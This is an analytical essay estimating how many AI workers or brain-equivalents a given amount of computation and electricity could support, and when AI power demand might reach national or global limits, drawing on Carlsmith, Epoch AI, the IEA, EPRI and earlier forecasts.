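The mechanistic method counts signals between brain cells, and Carlsmith gives it the most weight. The brain has about 1e11 neurons, connected by 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. Each neuron probably fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so 1e13 to 1e15 signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, that comes to 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Modelling whether each neuron fires, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, gives the same range. Carlsmith thinks this range probably covers learning too, though he is less sure of that. He expects slower chemical signals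 and other mechanisms to add little.

The functional method estimates the brain's computation by scaling up the computation needed to roughly imitate one part of it. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated that imitating the retina takes 1e9 calculations per second. The whole brain is 1e3 to 1e6 times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives 1e12 to 1e15. But neural networks that predict the retina's signals more accurately need far more computation, and scaling those up gives 1e16 to 1e20.

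Carlsmith also estimates the brain's computation from image recognition. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as well as people do needs 1e10 FLOP/s to handle ten images a second. His middle assumptions, which he calls "very made-up", are that this task occupies 1% of the visual cortex and that fully matching human vision would take 100 times as much computation. The visual cortex has 1–10% of the brain's neurons, so the estimate for the whole brain is 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s.

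The limit method starts from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At body temperature, 20 watts allows at most 7e21 erasures a second, or 7e20 FLOP/s if each operation erases ten bits. Carlsmith thinks there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 1e21 FLOP/s. The communication method, which he discusses only briefly, uses the traffic between brain cells as evidence of how much they compute.

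Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He does not claim that the brain performs 1e15 operations a second, or that this much is necessary. He compares his task to studying an old bridge to learn how many bricks would be enough for a new one, though a better design might need far fewer.

Sharma uses 1e16 FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's 1e15. This is defensible as a safety margin, since Carlsmith considers 1e15 only more likely than not to be enough, and 1e16 is also the top of his middle estimate from vision. But a higher requirement per brain gives fewer brain-equivalents, so a strict upper bound on their number should use 1e13 FLOP/s or less.

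### Dividing by 20 watts

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman estimates brain-equivalents from the brain's power use, without estimating how many operations it performs. He starts from the million watts per person that people could get by harvesting 5% or 10% of the sunlight reaching Earth. At 20 watts per brain, that would run 50,000 brain-equivalents for every person alive, or 4e14 in total. He adds that the budget could run 10,000 robots per person at the human body's 100 watts. Either use would take the whole million watts, so an economy would have to divide the power between them. With a billion times as much energy from the rest of the solar system, the number of brain-equivalents would rise to 50 trillion per person.

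This method assumes that computers will eventually do as much useful thinking per joule as brains do. Brains already reach that efficiency, so it is physically possible, but engineers may not be able to build computers that match it. If a brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, its efficiency is 5e13 FLOP/J, about 50 times what the newest AI hardware sustains.

Computers could become more energy-efficient than the brain. A mature CMOS system that sustained 8e14 FLOP/J after losses, the middle value in the earlier long-run estimates, would need 1.25 watts to run at 1e15 FLOP/s. If the brain's work takes 1e17 FLOP/s, the same system would need 125 watts to match it.

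### Counting tokens

AI systems already do some paid work, and their computing needs are easier to estimate than a brain's. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* applies this approach to OpenAI's computers in the autumn of 2025:

> AI workers = FLOP available per day ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per workday)

A token is about three-quarters of a word. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 480,000 H100-equivalents for running its models, or 44% of its computing stock. At 5–30% utilisation, this hardware would perform about 1e25 FLOP a day.

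Producing a token takes two floating-point operations (FLOP) for each active parameter, which is a stored number the model uses for that token. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, had 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token would have taken 1e11 to 6e11 FLOP. At that rate, OpenAI's computers could produce between 17 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

An estimate based on usage is similar. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter more for other software that uses the model, that comes to 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combines both estimates into a median of 19 trillion.

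The number of tokens in a workday is harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. If GPT-5 did as much work per token as a person, OpenAI could run 80 million AI workers. But on software tasks set by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a workday takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

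Epoch AI's combined median estimate is 7 million AI workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. These workers match people only on tasks that the model can do, so 7 million of them couldn't replace 7 million employees.

At 1e15 FLOP/s per brain, the same computers would support only about 120,000 brain-equivalents. Epoch AI's count of 7 million is about 60 times larger, although Epoch AI describes it as around 500 times larger. Working hours account for a factor of three, because a brain-equivalent that runs all day does three eight-hour shifts. The remaining factor of 20 arises because GPT-5 needed only about 5e13 FLOP/s to keep up with a person. That is within Carlsmith's range for the brain, although his figure covers everything a brain can do.

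Two rougher estimates are close to Epoch AI's. Casey Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that an hour of expert work takes about half an hour on one H100, again only for tasks that models can already do. Epoch AI's median implies about 12 minutes. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal website, assumes that a digital employee writes 100 tokens a second and uses about 650 watts. It estimates that the world's AI chips could support 6.8 million digital employees in early 2026, and that the available electricity could support 15.4 million.

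Those two totals count workers active at the same moment. A third estimate in the post, about 8 million, divides AI companies' revenue by the price of 160 hours of work a month, so it counts full-time employees. The three estimates therefore aren't directly comparable, though they look consistent. Chips that run all week could each cover four 40-hour weeks, so 6.8 million active workers would do the work of about 28 million full-time employees.

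At 100 tokens a second, an eight-hour day comes to 2.9 million tokens, close to the 2.7 million that Epoch AI's medians imply. The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because 01.me bases its figure on how fast models write, not on how much work they finish. The main weakness of the token method is that it depends on the number of tokens per unit of useful work. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, which estimates energy demand from AI labour, describes that number as poorly measured.

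### Three answers for 30 gigawatts

AI draws about 30 GW in late 2026. Suppose all of it ran AI workers. Each H100-equivalent needs about 2 kW at full load, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so OpenAI's 480,000 would need about 1 GW. At that power, Epoch AI's estimate of 1e25 FLOP a day equals 1.2e11 FLOP/J. This is well below the 1e12 FLOP/J in the earlier example of a 1 GW data centre, which assumed newer chips, and generating text also leaves arithmetic circuits idle.

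| Conversion | Power per AI worker | Running at once | As eight-hour workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain at 1e16 FLOP/s | 83 kW | 360,000 | 1.1 million |
| Brain at 1e15 FLOP/s | 8.3 kW | 3.6 million | 11 million |
| Tokens, Epoch AI's median | 410 W | 73 million | 220 million |
| Brain's 20 watts | 20 W | 1.5 billion | 4.5 billion |

The highest estimate is about 4,000 times the lowest. Carlsmith's full range is wider, from 36,000 to 360 million brain-equivalents. Epoch AI's 90% range scales to between 13 million and 9 billion eight-hour workers. On the same basis, 01.me's 650 watts gives about 140 million workers, and Casey Milkweed's half-hour gives about 90 million. The token estimates agree within a factor of three, though Epoch AI and Casey Milkweed rely on similar software tasks.

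The 20-watt row is far higher because it is based on hardware that doesn't exist yet, so it is not an estimate for 2026. The gap between the token row and the brain rows comes from software, because today's models do some kinds of work with much less computation than Carlsmith's central figure for a whole brain.

For the next few years, the token method is best because researchers can measure its inputs and update them. In October 2026 Epoch AI concluded that the AI computing build-out could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. The table's figure of 220 million also exceeds the American labour force of about 165 million, but it would fall to about 97 million if AI companies gave only 44% of their computing to running models, as OpenAI did.

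### The claim of 1e17 virtual workers

Erdil and Besiroglu give the best-known estimate for the whole Earth. They divide 1e40 FLOP/year by about 1e23 FLOP/year per person and get 1e17 virtual workers, or about 12 million for every person alive. They estimate that the workforce could grow only three to four orders of magnitude beyond the present population if each virtual worker also needed goods and services that used as much energy as a person does today.

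The paper attributes the 1e23 to Carlsmith, but his central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s is 3.2e22 FLOP/year, which the paper rounds to 3e22 elsewhere. Using 3e22 raises the count of brain-equivalents to 3e17. This threefold difference hardly matters compared with the total of 1e40, which present kinds of chips are unlikely to reach.

GATE, Epoch AI's growth model, assumes a much higher requirement of 1e24 FLOP/year (3.2e16 FLOP/s) per worker for the hardest tasks, with an uncertainty of two orders of magnitude either way. Epoch AI raises Carlsmith's estimate of 3e22 FLOP/year by one to two orders of magnitude on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. This adjustment is questionable because Carlsmith was already estimating what a computer would need to match the brain's performance. His range includes requirements as high as GATE's, but the brain's low power use is no reason to expect one.

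The compute requirement in GATE also depends on the task. The easiest tasks need only 1e15 FLOP/year, a figure based on software that reads printed characters, and the hardest need nine orders of magnitude more. A single head count derived from GATE's total compute is therefore the number of workers doing the hardest jobs in the economy.

The table divides three totals for Earth by three requirements. The last column uses the 5e13 FLOP/s implied by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.

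| Total for Earth (FLOP/year) | At 1e24 per worker | At 3.2e22 per worker | At 1.6e21 per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e40, Erdil and Besiroglu | 1e16 | 3e17 | 6e18 |
| 2e38, GATE's default | 2e14 | 6e15 | 1e17 |
| 1e37, middle estimate for a heat-limited Earth | 1e13 | 3e14 | 6e15 |

The claim of 1e17 is therefore possible even with GATE's total, but only if AI workers can do every job with as little computation as GPT-5 used on software tasks. At Carlsmith's central figure, the heat-limited estimate gives 3e14 brain-equivalents, or about 40,000 per person. Shulman's 50,000 is close by coincidence. He assumes about 20 times as much power for AI, but also 20 watts per brain-equivalent instead of 1.25.

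Even the lowest number in the table, 1e13, is over 1,000 times the world's population. Uncertainty about the compute needed per worker can change the count by several orders of magnitude, but AI workers could still greatly outnumber people. How so many workers would affect economic output is a separate question.

### What the count hides

FLOP/s doesn't measure how much memory a chip has or how quickly it can read that memory. Jake Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, estimates that a network as large as the brain would need about 1,000 graphics chips from 2021 to hold it in memory. Those chips could do enough arithmetic to run about 1,000 copies of the network at the brain's speed, so a single copy would need almost as much hardware as 1,000 copies. Dividing total FLOP/s by an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s therefore works for a large population of identical minds, but overstates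 how many different minds the hardware could run.

Memory speed also limits how fast each copy can work. If a model has 100 billion active parameters of 4 bits each, a chip has to read 50 gigabytes to produce one token in a single conversation. Nvidia's Rubin chip can read 19.2 terabytes a second, so it could produce at most about 380 tokens a second for that conversation. Engineers can go faster by spreading the model over more chips, but then the chips use time and energy to exchange data.

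The count treats one AI system running at ten times human speed as equal to ten running at human speed. The two are equally good for answering customers' letters, but the single fast system may finish a long proof or a difficult piece of debugging much sooner, because each step depends on the one before. Speed in tokens can also overstate how much work a system does. At 100 tokens a second, an AI system writes about 12 times as fast as a person thinks, by Epoch AI's measure, but it uses about 11 times as many tokens for the same task, so it does roughly as much work as one person.

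A brain-equivalent is an amount of computation, and how much it can achieve depends on its software. Shulman argues that every copy could run the best software in the world, so brain-equivalents should be compared with the most skilled people. Someone who earned $100 an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year would make $876,000. Fifty thousand such workers would cost about $44 billion a year at today's wages, which Shulman rounds up to more than $50 billion. But today's wages are a poor guide to the value of their work, because such a large supply of skilled labour would push wages down.

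AI skill still varies widely by task. According to 01.me, the best agent of early 2026 succeeded on 72.7% of tasks in OSWorld, a test of operating a computer through its screen, compared with 72.4% for people, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. The post estimates AI output on code and documents at 10 to 100 times a person's. If these figures are right, a thousand AI workers could replace a few hundred people who operate software through a screen, or tens of thousands who write code and documents.

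A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so an AI worker that runs all year works about 4.4 times as long. Estimates that start from tokens per workday already include this advantage, so multiplying them by 4.4 would count it twice.

Software improvements also keep reducing the computation a task needs. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Cheaper chips and lower profit margins account for some of that, so computation per task has probably fallen more slowly. Even so, a figure for tokens or FLOP per workday can be badly out of date after a year.

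Developers can use these savings to run more workers or to build better ones. 01.me predicts that they will choose better models until about 2028, which would keep the cost of each worker flat. It projects 72 billion digital workers by 2035, but multiplying its own figures for growth in chips and model efficiency gives only 21 billion.

In the long run, better software could matter as much as better chips. GATE assumes by default that software efficiency can improve up to 10,000-fold, with a possible range of 50-fold to 100-million-fold. A 10,000-fold gain would raise its count of AI workers on the hardest tasks from 2e14 to 2e18. A worker count based on present software is therefore not an upper bound, even when the total compute used to calculate it is.

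### The argument that superintelligence needs too much power

Some researchers have used the same kind of conversion to argue that energy rules out very capable AI altogether. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, estimate the power that an AI system would need to surpass humanity:

> power needed = power of one brain × efficiency gap between brains and computers × number of brains to match × margin of superiority

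One estimate assumes that a human brain runs on 12 watts and that a computer needs 2.7e13 times as much power to do the same work. It sets the target for a superintelligent system at three times the capacity of 8 billion brains. It counts all 8 billion because human achievements come from groups, and it uses a factor of three because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Such a system would need 7.8e24 watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. Surpassing a single person by the same factor would still take 9.7e14 watts, around 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

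The estimate depends almost entirely on the efficiency gap, which comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Its supercomputer used 270 kW to simulate 10 million neurons and ran about 30,000 times slower than real time. Scaling up to a human brain gives 2.7 GW, and running in real time would take 30,000 times as much power. The paper gives 9e8 as the result of dividing 2.7 GW by 12 watts, but the correct result is 2.2e8, so its final figures are four times too high.

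| Assumption | Power for one brain (W) | To surpass one person (W) | To surpass all people (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiefel and Coggan, as published | 3.2e14 | 9.7e14 | 7.8e24 |
| The same, with the slip corrected | 8.1e13 | 2.4e14 | 1.9e24 |
| 1e15 FLOP/s on the newest AI hardware | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.4e13 |
| 1e15 FLOP/s on mature CMOS | 1.25 | 4 | 3e10 |

With Carlsmith's figure and the newest hardware, surpassing the computation of one human brain would take about as much power as an electric kettle uses. It would take about seven times the world's electricity consumption to surpass all human brains combined. Mature CMOS would lower that requirement to 30 GW, which AI already uses.

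The disagreement is about how much biological detail matters. Simulating a human brain at full speed with the Blue Brain model would take about 4e23 FLOP/s, over 400 million times Carlsmith's figure. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but argue it must do the same amount of computation, including the chemistry inside each cell. They call their estimate a lower bound because the simulation leaves out many processes. Carlsmith would reply that a process inside a cell matters to thinking only if it changes the signals the cell sends, and that a much simpler model can often predict those signals.

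AI progress strongly favours Carlsmith's view. By early 2026 AI agents could write software for hours without supervision, and Epoch AI estimates that such work takes around 5e13 FLOP/s per worker, roughly a nine-billionth of what the detailed simulation would need. Stiefel and Coggan don't count success in limited domains as human-level intelligence, and AI systems still can't do everything people can. But they can do a growing range of tasks without simulating cells, and Stiefel and Coggan's power estimate could be right only if the remaining abilities needed billions of times more computation than those AI already has.

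The argument does hold against the narrower plan of creating a mind by simulating a human brain in molecular detail on present hardware, which would take more power than is available.

### The argument that brains are already near the limit

*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which reports the result of a small contest to test Cannell's claims, summarizes his argument that no physical system could do much better than the brain on speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth at the same time. If he is right, AI will match the brain's efficiency only after chip designers have made most of the possible gains, which would leave little room for better hardware to take AI far beyond people.

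Cannell adds up the least energy that the brain's parts could use. In his model, sending a bit reliably along a wire takes about 1e-19 joules per nanometre. The brain has about a million kilometres of wiring, which carries roughly 10 bits a second, so signalling would take at least 1 watt. The synapses perform 1e14 to 1e15 operations a second. He estimates that each operation needs about 1e-15 joules, because representing a value to 8-bit precision takes around 100,000 charged particles. That adds 0.1 to 1 watt. The brain uses 10 to 20 watts, so he concludes that its energy use is within a factor of ten or so of the minimum.

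Critics first attacked Cannell's figure for the energy lost in wires. One contestant calculated that an ordinary coaxial cable would lose less energy than this supposed minimum. The contest's organiser, initially a supporter, became much more sceptical and judged the physical model behind the figure "likely invalid". The figure does describe ordinary chips fairly well. With the capacitance that Ho and colleagues use in their CMOS study, a wire at 1 volt loses 2e-19 joules per nanometre each time the chip charges and discharges it. At 0.1 volts it would lose a hundredth of that. Cannell's figure therefore depends on the choice of voltage and design and is not set by the laws of physics.

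Another commenter in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* objects to comparing FLOP with synaptic operations at all. A FLOP is a precisely defined arithmetic operation, but there is no equivalent definition of what a synaptic operation achieves. Even if every synapse worked at the physical limit, the brain could still use far more synapses than a better-designed mind would need. This objection is the more damaging one because it would hold even if Cannell's physics were correct.

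Cannell's estimate for synapses barely affects the bounds on total computation. His figure of 1e-15 joules per 8-bit operation is equivalent to 1e15 operations per joule, close to Ho and colleagues' CMOS ceiling of 1.2e15 FLOP/J at 8 bits.

Power use may also matter less than either side assumes. A commenter in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* argues that the dispute over energy efficiency is unimportant, even if a human-level AI used 1,000 times as much power as a brain. Such a system would draw 20 kilowatts and, at Epoch AI's costs for a data centre, would cost about $24 an hour in total, only 7% of it for electricity. That is cheap for expert work but not for routine jobs.

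Recent progress weakens the argument that AI will advance slowly because brains are more energy-efficient than chips. Chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, while the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold. Energy efficiency therefore explains only a small part of the improvement, and software can keep improving after chips approach their efficiency limit.

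Cannell doesn't think energy would keep AI workers scarce. He estimates that, with the right software, a brain-sized AI agent would need 1 kW or less on 2021 hardware, and that the world could support billions of them without dramatically increasing its power production. That is too optimistic at 1 kW each, since 3 billion agents would use about as much electricity as the whole world does now. If each agent needed only the roughly 10 watts he expects from brain-like chips, 3 billion would use about 30 GW.

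## Estimating when AI electricity demand would reach a limit

A date for AI running out of power depends on three inputs: the present demand, the limit, and the yearly growth in demand.

> years to a limit = ln(limit ÷ present demand) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and growth of 50% a year is entered as 0.5. AI draws about 30 GW worldwide, with perhaps half of that, or 15 GW, in the United States. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) attributes 15–25% of American data centres' electricity to AI, which provides a rough check on the American figure. That share of the data centres' 2024 total is 3 to 5.5 GW, and two doublings since then would make it 12 to 22 GW.

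For example, if the limit were all American electricity, about 520 GW, it would be 35 times AI's present demand. If that demand grew by 50% a year, it would reach the limit in ln(35) / ln(1.5) = 3.55 / 0.405 ≈ 8.8 years, in late 2035.

| Limit | Size (GW) | At 25% a year | At 50% a year | At 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of US electricity | 52 | 5.6 years (2032) | 3.1 years (2030) | 1.8 years (2028) |
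| All US electricity | 520 | 15.9 years (2042) | 8.7 years (2035) | 5.1 years (2032) |
| World electricity | 3,300 | 21.1 years (2048) | 11.6 years (2038) | 6.8 years (2033) |
| World primary energy | 20,000 | 29.1 years (2056) | 16.0 years (2043) | 9.4 years (2036) |

The dates are calculated from the start of 2027, starting at 15 GW for the American rows and 30 GW for the world rows. The last row overstates the limit, because that energy would yield only about 8,000 GW of electricity. At 50% growth, AI would reach that level two years sooner than the row shows.

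All three growth rates have some support. In Epoch AI's trend, AI's power demand doubles every year, and Gartner's figures for AI servers rise by 84% in 2026. The IEA found that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and its projection for 2030 implies growth of about 25% a year.

A tenfold larger limit delays the date by 10.3 years at 25% annual growth, 5.7 years at 50% and 3.3 years at 100%, however large the original limit was. If AI demand grew by 50% a year, it would reach even Carl Shulman's planet-wide solar power, a thousand times present primary energy, only 17 years after it reached present primary energy. Because growth is exponential, errors in present demand also matter little. At 50% growth, the dates would be 1.7 years later if AI now draws 15 GW and 1.7 years earlier if it draws 60 GW. The growth rate matters far more, since cutting it from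 50% to 25% nearly doubles the wait.

The limit can grow too. If supply grows by a steady percentage, the formula needs one more term:

> years to a growing limit = ln(limit ÷ present demand) ÷ [ln(1 + demand growth) − ln(1 + supply growth)]

IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026) forecasts that world electricity consumption will rise by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. If supply kept growing at 3.7% a year, AI demand growing at 25% a year would reach it after 25 years, instead of 21 with constant supply. If AI demand doubled every year, supply growth would delay the limit by less than five months.

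### Growth rates that give the wrong date

A common mistake is to use the growth of computation as the growth of power. More efficient chips absorb part of the increase:

> power growth factor = compute growth factor ÷ efficiency growth factor

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a joint study with Epoch AI, applies this to Nvidia's chips. The chips' combined computing power was growing 2.3-fold a year and their efficiency 1.4-fold, so their power demand was growing 64% a year. At that rate, AI's demand would reach the world's present electricity consumption in 9.5 years. Using the 2.3-fold growth in computing power instead would wrongly give 5.6 years, because it leaves out the efficiency gains.

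The power used by the largest training runs grows faster still. The computation they use has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. EPRI expects efficiency to improve by 33–52% a year and runs to last 10–20% longer each year, which spreads the work over more days. The power needed for one run would then grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, from 100–150 MW in 2025 to 4–16 GW in 2030.

That trend can't be a guide to AI's total demand for long, because one run can't use more power than the whole industry. In 2025 the largest run used a little over 1% of AI's power capacity. If the largest run's power use kept growing 2.6-fold a year and AI's total capacity 1.64-fold, the run would overtake the total around 2034.

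Growth in investment is another poor substitute. One forecast that EPRI considers has AI investment rising by only 5% a year, but even constant spending adds new capacity every year. The forecast takes world AI capacity from 10 GW to 60 GW in five years, which is growth of 43% a year. (A second forecast, with investment rising by 40% a year, appears in the study as 100 GW. The method described in its footnote gives about 160.)

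### Current projections to 2030

| Projection | Evidence it starts from | What it covers | Result for 2030 | Implied yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2026 | Server shipments | All data centres, world | 950 TWh | 14% |
| Lawrence Berkeley, June 2026 | Planned equipment shipments | All data centres, US | 9.5–15.3% of electricity | 16–28% (of the share) |
| EPRI, February 2026 | Planned building projects | All data centres, US | 380–790 TWh, or 9–17% of electricity | 13–27% |
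| EPRI and Epoch AI, August 2025 | Chip output and investment | AI power capacity, US | 30–70 GW | 43–70% |

The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, and its November outlook is only slightly higher. It forecasts that growth in AI's electricity use will slow markedly. If electricity use at AI-focused sites kept growing by 50% a year, as it did in 2025, those sites alone would use almost 1,200 TWh in 2030, more than the agency expects from all data centres. The agency says supply-chain shortages have made faster growth less likely in the near term, but it sees room for higher demand after 2030.

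The agency's range comes from its 2025 report. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that data centres would use about 700 TWh in 2035 if companies adopted AI slowly and local bottlenecks persisted, 970 TWh if efficiency improved faster, and over 1,700 TWh if adoption were rapid and construction easier. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article by a reviewer of that report, the IEA's only significant change in 2026 was to lower its highest case for the next few years because of physical limits on construction.

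Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) gives a central estimate that data centres will use 11.8% of US electricity by 2030. *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) puts their current share at about 4.5%. A steady rise between those two figures would take data centres past 10% in about 2029. AI alone would reach 10% somewhat later, which fits the 25% and 50% growth rates in the first row of the dating table better than the 100% rate.

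EPRI counts building projects instead of equipment. Its middle scenario comes to 13% and includes everything under construction, three-quarters of the projects in advanced planning and a tenth of those in early planning. The two ranges are nearly the same, which is moderately good evidence for both. They aren't fully independent, since a developer who cancels a building also cancels the order for its servers.

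Both organisations have had to raise their projections. Lawrence Berkeley's 2024 range was 6.7–12.0% by 2028, and EPRI's new projections are about 60% higher than those it made in 2024. The joint study by EPRI and Epoch AI went out of date even faster. Its projections start from an assumed 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2025 and reach 17 GW a year later on the fastest path, at 70% growth. Epoch AI later counted 30 GW at the end of 2025. It now allows slightly more power per chip, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

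### Sharma's date for training compute

Sharma gives an earlier date than any of these projections would suggest. Sharma concludes that training compute will outgrow reasonable global energy budgets by the mid-2030s if it keeps growing at its historical rate and efficiency does not improve substantially.

He puts the largest training run of 2026 at 3e26 FLOP, which takes 3e14 joules, or 83 GWh, at 1e12 FLOP/J. He considers growth of 3.51-fold a year, from his own fit to twelve models, and 4.2-fold a year, from an earlier published estimate.

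| One training run in 2035 | Compute grows 3.51-fold a year | Compute grows 4.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Energy at 2026 efficiency | 6,700 TWh | 34,000 TWh |
| Share of the world's present electricity | 24% | 118% |
| Share of present primary energy | 4% | 20% |
| Energy if efficiency improves by 40% a year | 330 TWh | 1,600 TWh |
| Share of the world's present electricity | 1.1% | 5.7% |

The arithmetic supports Sharma in that a quarter of the world's electricity is surely more than one training run could reasonably use. It doesn't support the stronger claim that training would use up the world's energy by then. Even at the faster rate and with no improvement in chips, a run would not match the world's present primary energy use until 2036.

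The condition about efficiency is the weak point. If chips keep improving by 40% a year, a single run would reach the world's present electricity consumption between about 2037 and 2040. Sharma accepts that the slower trend is feasible with continued progress. He also runs a tenfold-a-year case as a stress test, which at 2026 efficiency would require nearly 500 times the world's primary energy in 2035.

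Money would run out before energy in all of these cases. Epoch AI's data centre costs come to about $1.20 per kWh, including the hardware, so the 6,700 TWh run would cost around $8 trillion.

### Earlier dates and what became of them

People have been extrapolating computers' electricity use to alarming totals since the 1990s. In the 1999 *Forbes* article "Dig More Coal – the PCs Are Coming", Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote that the digital economy could use half of the American grid's electricity within a decade. They estimated that the internet already used 8% of the country's electricity, partly by assuming that a typical PC with its peripherals needed about 1,000 watts.

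Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley checked the estimate one type of equipment at a time and found it about eight times too high. PCs drew far less than 1,000 watts, and office and telecommunications equipment together used around 3% of the country's electricity.

The wrong starting point explains only part of the failure. Going from 8% to 50% in ten years takes growth of 20% a year. By the dating formula, starting from 1% at the same growth rate would delay reaching 50% by only 11 years, to about 2020. But data centres still used only 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, so the assumed growth rate was also too high.

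Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler made the next widely quoted forecast in 2015, in "On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology". They extrapolated the growth of data traffic and assumed the electricity needed per unit of traffic would fall more slowly than traffic grew. They forecast that communication technology, including phones, networks and data centres, would use 21% of the world's electricity in 2030 in their expected case and 51% in the worst case. Data centres alone would use about 3,000 TWh in the expected case, 8,000 TWh in the worst and 1,100 TWh in the best.

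Traffic grew as they expected, but electricity use rose only slightly. In "Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates", published in *Science* in 2020, Eric Masanet, Koomey and three co-authors estimated that the world's data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, while their workload grew 6.5-fold. The energy used per unit of work fell by about 20% a year because servers became more efficient, operators learned to run many jobs on one machine, and companies moved work from inefficient server rooms to large cloud sites.

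Even after the AI boom, the IEA's 2030 projection for data centres is below Andrae and Edler's best case. In 2020, Andrae cut his expected figure for 2030 to roughly 1,000 TWh, which now looks about right, although he could not have known how much of it AI would use.

The semiconductor industry's projected dates for reaching a limit are still in the future. In 2015, "Rebooting the IT Revolution", a report from two American industry bodies, projected that computing would need more energy than the world produces by about 2040. It multiplied a rapidly growing amount of computation by the energy that systems then used per bit. The industry's 2021 "Decadal Plan for Semiconductors" repeated the warning, with computing's energy use doubling about every three years while world energy production rose by about 2% a year.

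For those two rates to meet in 2040, computing would have had to use roughly 3,000 TWh in 2021, about ten times what data centres used then and well above most estimates for all computers, phones and networks together. The growth rate was also too high. According to the IEA, data centres' consumption grew by 12% a year in the five years to 2024, doubling every six years. At that rate, it would not reach present primary energy until the 2070s. Both plans were arguments for funding research into more efficient chips, and they were reasonable warnings about what would happen without it, but they have little value as forecasts.

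In the dating table, AI's demand would equal primary energy in 2043 at 50% growth, which is close to the industry's date. This is a reason to distrust 50% as a long-run rate, not evidence that the industry was right. All these forecasts extended one fast trend and assumed that something else would stay fixed, but it later changed.

Extrapolation can just as easily underestimate growth. Data Center Dynamics reports that American data centres' electricity use was stable at about 60 TWh between 2014 and 2016. By 2023 it was 176 TWh, an average rise of 17% a year. Efficiency was still improving, but demand for AI grew faster. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, while newer uses such as agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. The history is therefore a good reason to distrust projected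 dates decades away, but it is weak evidence against rapid growth over the next five years.

### What slows demand before it reaches a limit

AI would face several narrower limits before it used all of a country's electricity. A large data centre takes about two years to build. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) puts the average wait at two to three years for a transformer, which converts the grid's high voltage to one the site can use, and around five years for a gas turbine. A grid connection can take even longer.

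Developers can avoid the wait for the grid by generating power on site, but they then need turbines, orders for which rose 70% in 2025. A site that relies on its own gas plant must also install 30–70% more generating capacity than it needs, to cover breakdowns and the sudden swings in power that AI work causes. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of such plants to supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Only about a fifth of the American projects it tracks by satellite have begun clearing land or building.

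Chips are scarce because of a memory shortage. AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data quickly. Each gigabyte takes three times as much factory capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. The IEA reports that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, and the agency expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

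Construction workers could become scarce too. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Patel and Dean, 2025) notes that the 1.2 GW Stargate site in Abilene employed over 5,000 people. At that ratio, 100 GW would require 417,000. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers. All 417,000 would be needed only if every site were built at once. If each site took two years and construction were spread evenly over six, a third as many workers could build them all by moving from site to site. That would still strain the supply of electricians, though higher pay could attract some from other work.

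Finance may be the tightest limit on very fast growth. Chips are improving at similar rates in computation per watt and computation per dollar, so each dollar invested still adds about the same power demand, and investment has to grow as fast as power. The largest cloud companies plan to spend $715 billion in 2026, 75% more than in 2025, and the IEA calculates that this will use almost all the cash they generate. At around $45,000 per kilowatt, that spending would pay for about 16 GW of advanced AI data centres.

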